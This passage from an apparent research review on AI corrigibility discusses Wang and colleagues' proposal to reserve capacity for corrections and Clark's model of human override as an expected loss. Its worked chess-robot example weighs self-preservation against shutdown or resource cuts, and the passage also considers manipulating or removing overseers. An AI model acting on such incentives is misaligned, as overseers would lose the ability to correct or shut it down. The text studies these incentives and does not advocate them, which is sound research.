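Wang and colleagues suggest that utility maximisation could push systems in this direction, since feedback sometimes lowers the utility they expect, but their experiment offers only slight evidence. They trained a simple classifier, stopping one version at a fixed limit and letting another continue to more than twice that limit. Accuracy on ordinary data was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same small correction then improved the first version by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. The reported spread in each figure is more than 0.003, so the difference could easily be noise. The classifier also didn't modify itself. Research they cite on continual learning gives better evidence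 that neural networks can lose the ability to learn from new data as training goes on.

To prevent this, they propose rejecting any change that makes the system respond too weakly to a standard set of corrections, and reserving some capacity for corrections alone. An optimiser would have a reason to use that reserve for its ordinary work. For example, the chess robot would lose about 2.6 wins if it had to keep ten of its 100 gigabytes free for corrections. The reserve and the test therefore need the same protection from the system as the two gates in Wang and colleagues' earlier work.

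Their proposal directly addresses a system's mistakes about its own changes, because it measures the system after each change instead of relying on the system's forecast. It is less relevant to cuts in resources, since removing a processor works just as well on a system that can't learn.

### Human override as a loss

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, works out what human control looks like to a system that none of these designs has changed. People can modify, cap, suspend or end the system's pursuit of its goal. If they do so with probability *v* and the average loss is *L*, the system's expected achievement falls by

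*d* = *v* × *L*.

Correction includes cuts in resources as well as shutdown. A 10% chance of shutdown lowers the chess robot's expected 600 wins by 60, while a 50% chance of the cut to 64 gigabytes lowers them by five, so the robot has much less reason to resist the cut.

Whether it acts on that reason depends on its options. Clark compares accepting the risk with making itself indispensable, influencing the overseers, and removing them. Suppose trying to influence its overseers would lose the robot five wins but give it a 50% chance of recovering 40 of the 60. If there were a 10% chance that they noticed and shut it down, the extra risk would lose it 54 wins on average, leaving it 39 wins worse off overall. If the chance were 1%, it would come out 9.6 wins ahead. Clark gives no estimates for real systems, so the analysis identifies an incentive but doesn't predict what any system will do.

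A system that cares about human welfare has no reason to get rid of humanity, but Clark argues it may still have a reason to manipulate the people who can override it. Clark puts their number at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 in a million. If the system's goal adds up everyone's welfare and counts only the harm to the people manipulated, that harm is a tiny part of the total, and it would deter the system only if manipulation offered even less gain. The argument depends heavily on what welfare includes. If everyone loses something when the overseers fall under the system's influence, the small number of overseers no longer matters. Clark also accepts that the argument has no force where people were unlikely to intervene anyway, and less force for systems with modest effects.

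Clark's argument doesn't cover Thornley's agents, because it assumes complete preferences. It also doesn't cover systems that expect human intervention to correct their mistakes. If the chess robot believes there is a 20% chance that its latest rewrite contains a bug that would lose it 100 wins, and that its engineers would find the bug, their oversight is worth 20 wins to it. It expects to lose only five wins from a possible cut in memory, so it would rather keep the engineers. But this reason for accepting oversight depends on the robot's beliefs about its rewrites. If it wrongly became certain that they contained no bugs, it would expect oversight to lose it five wins and gain it nothing.
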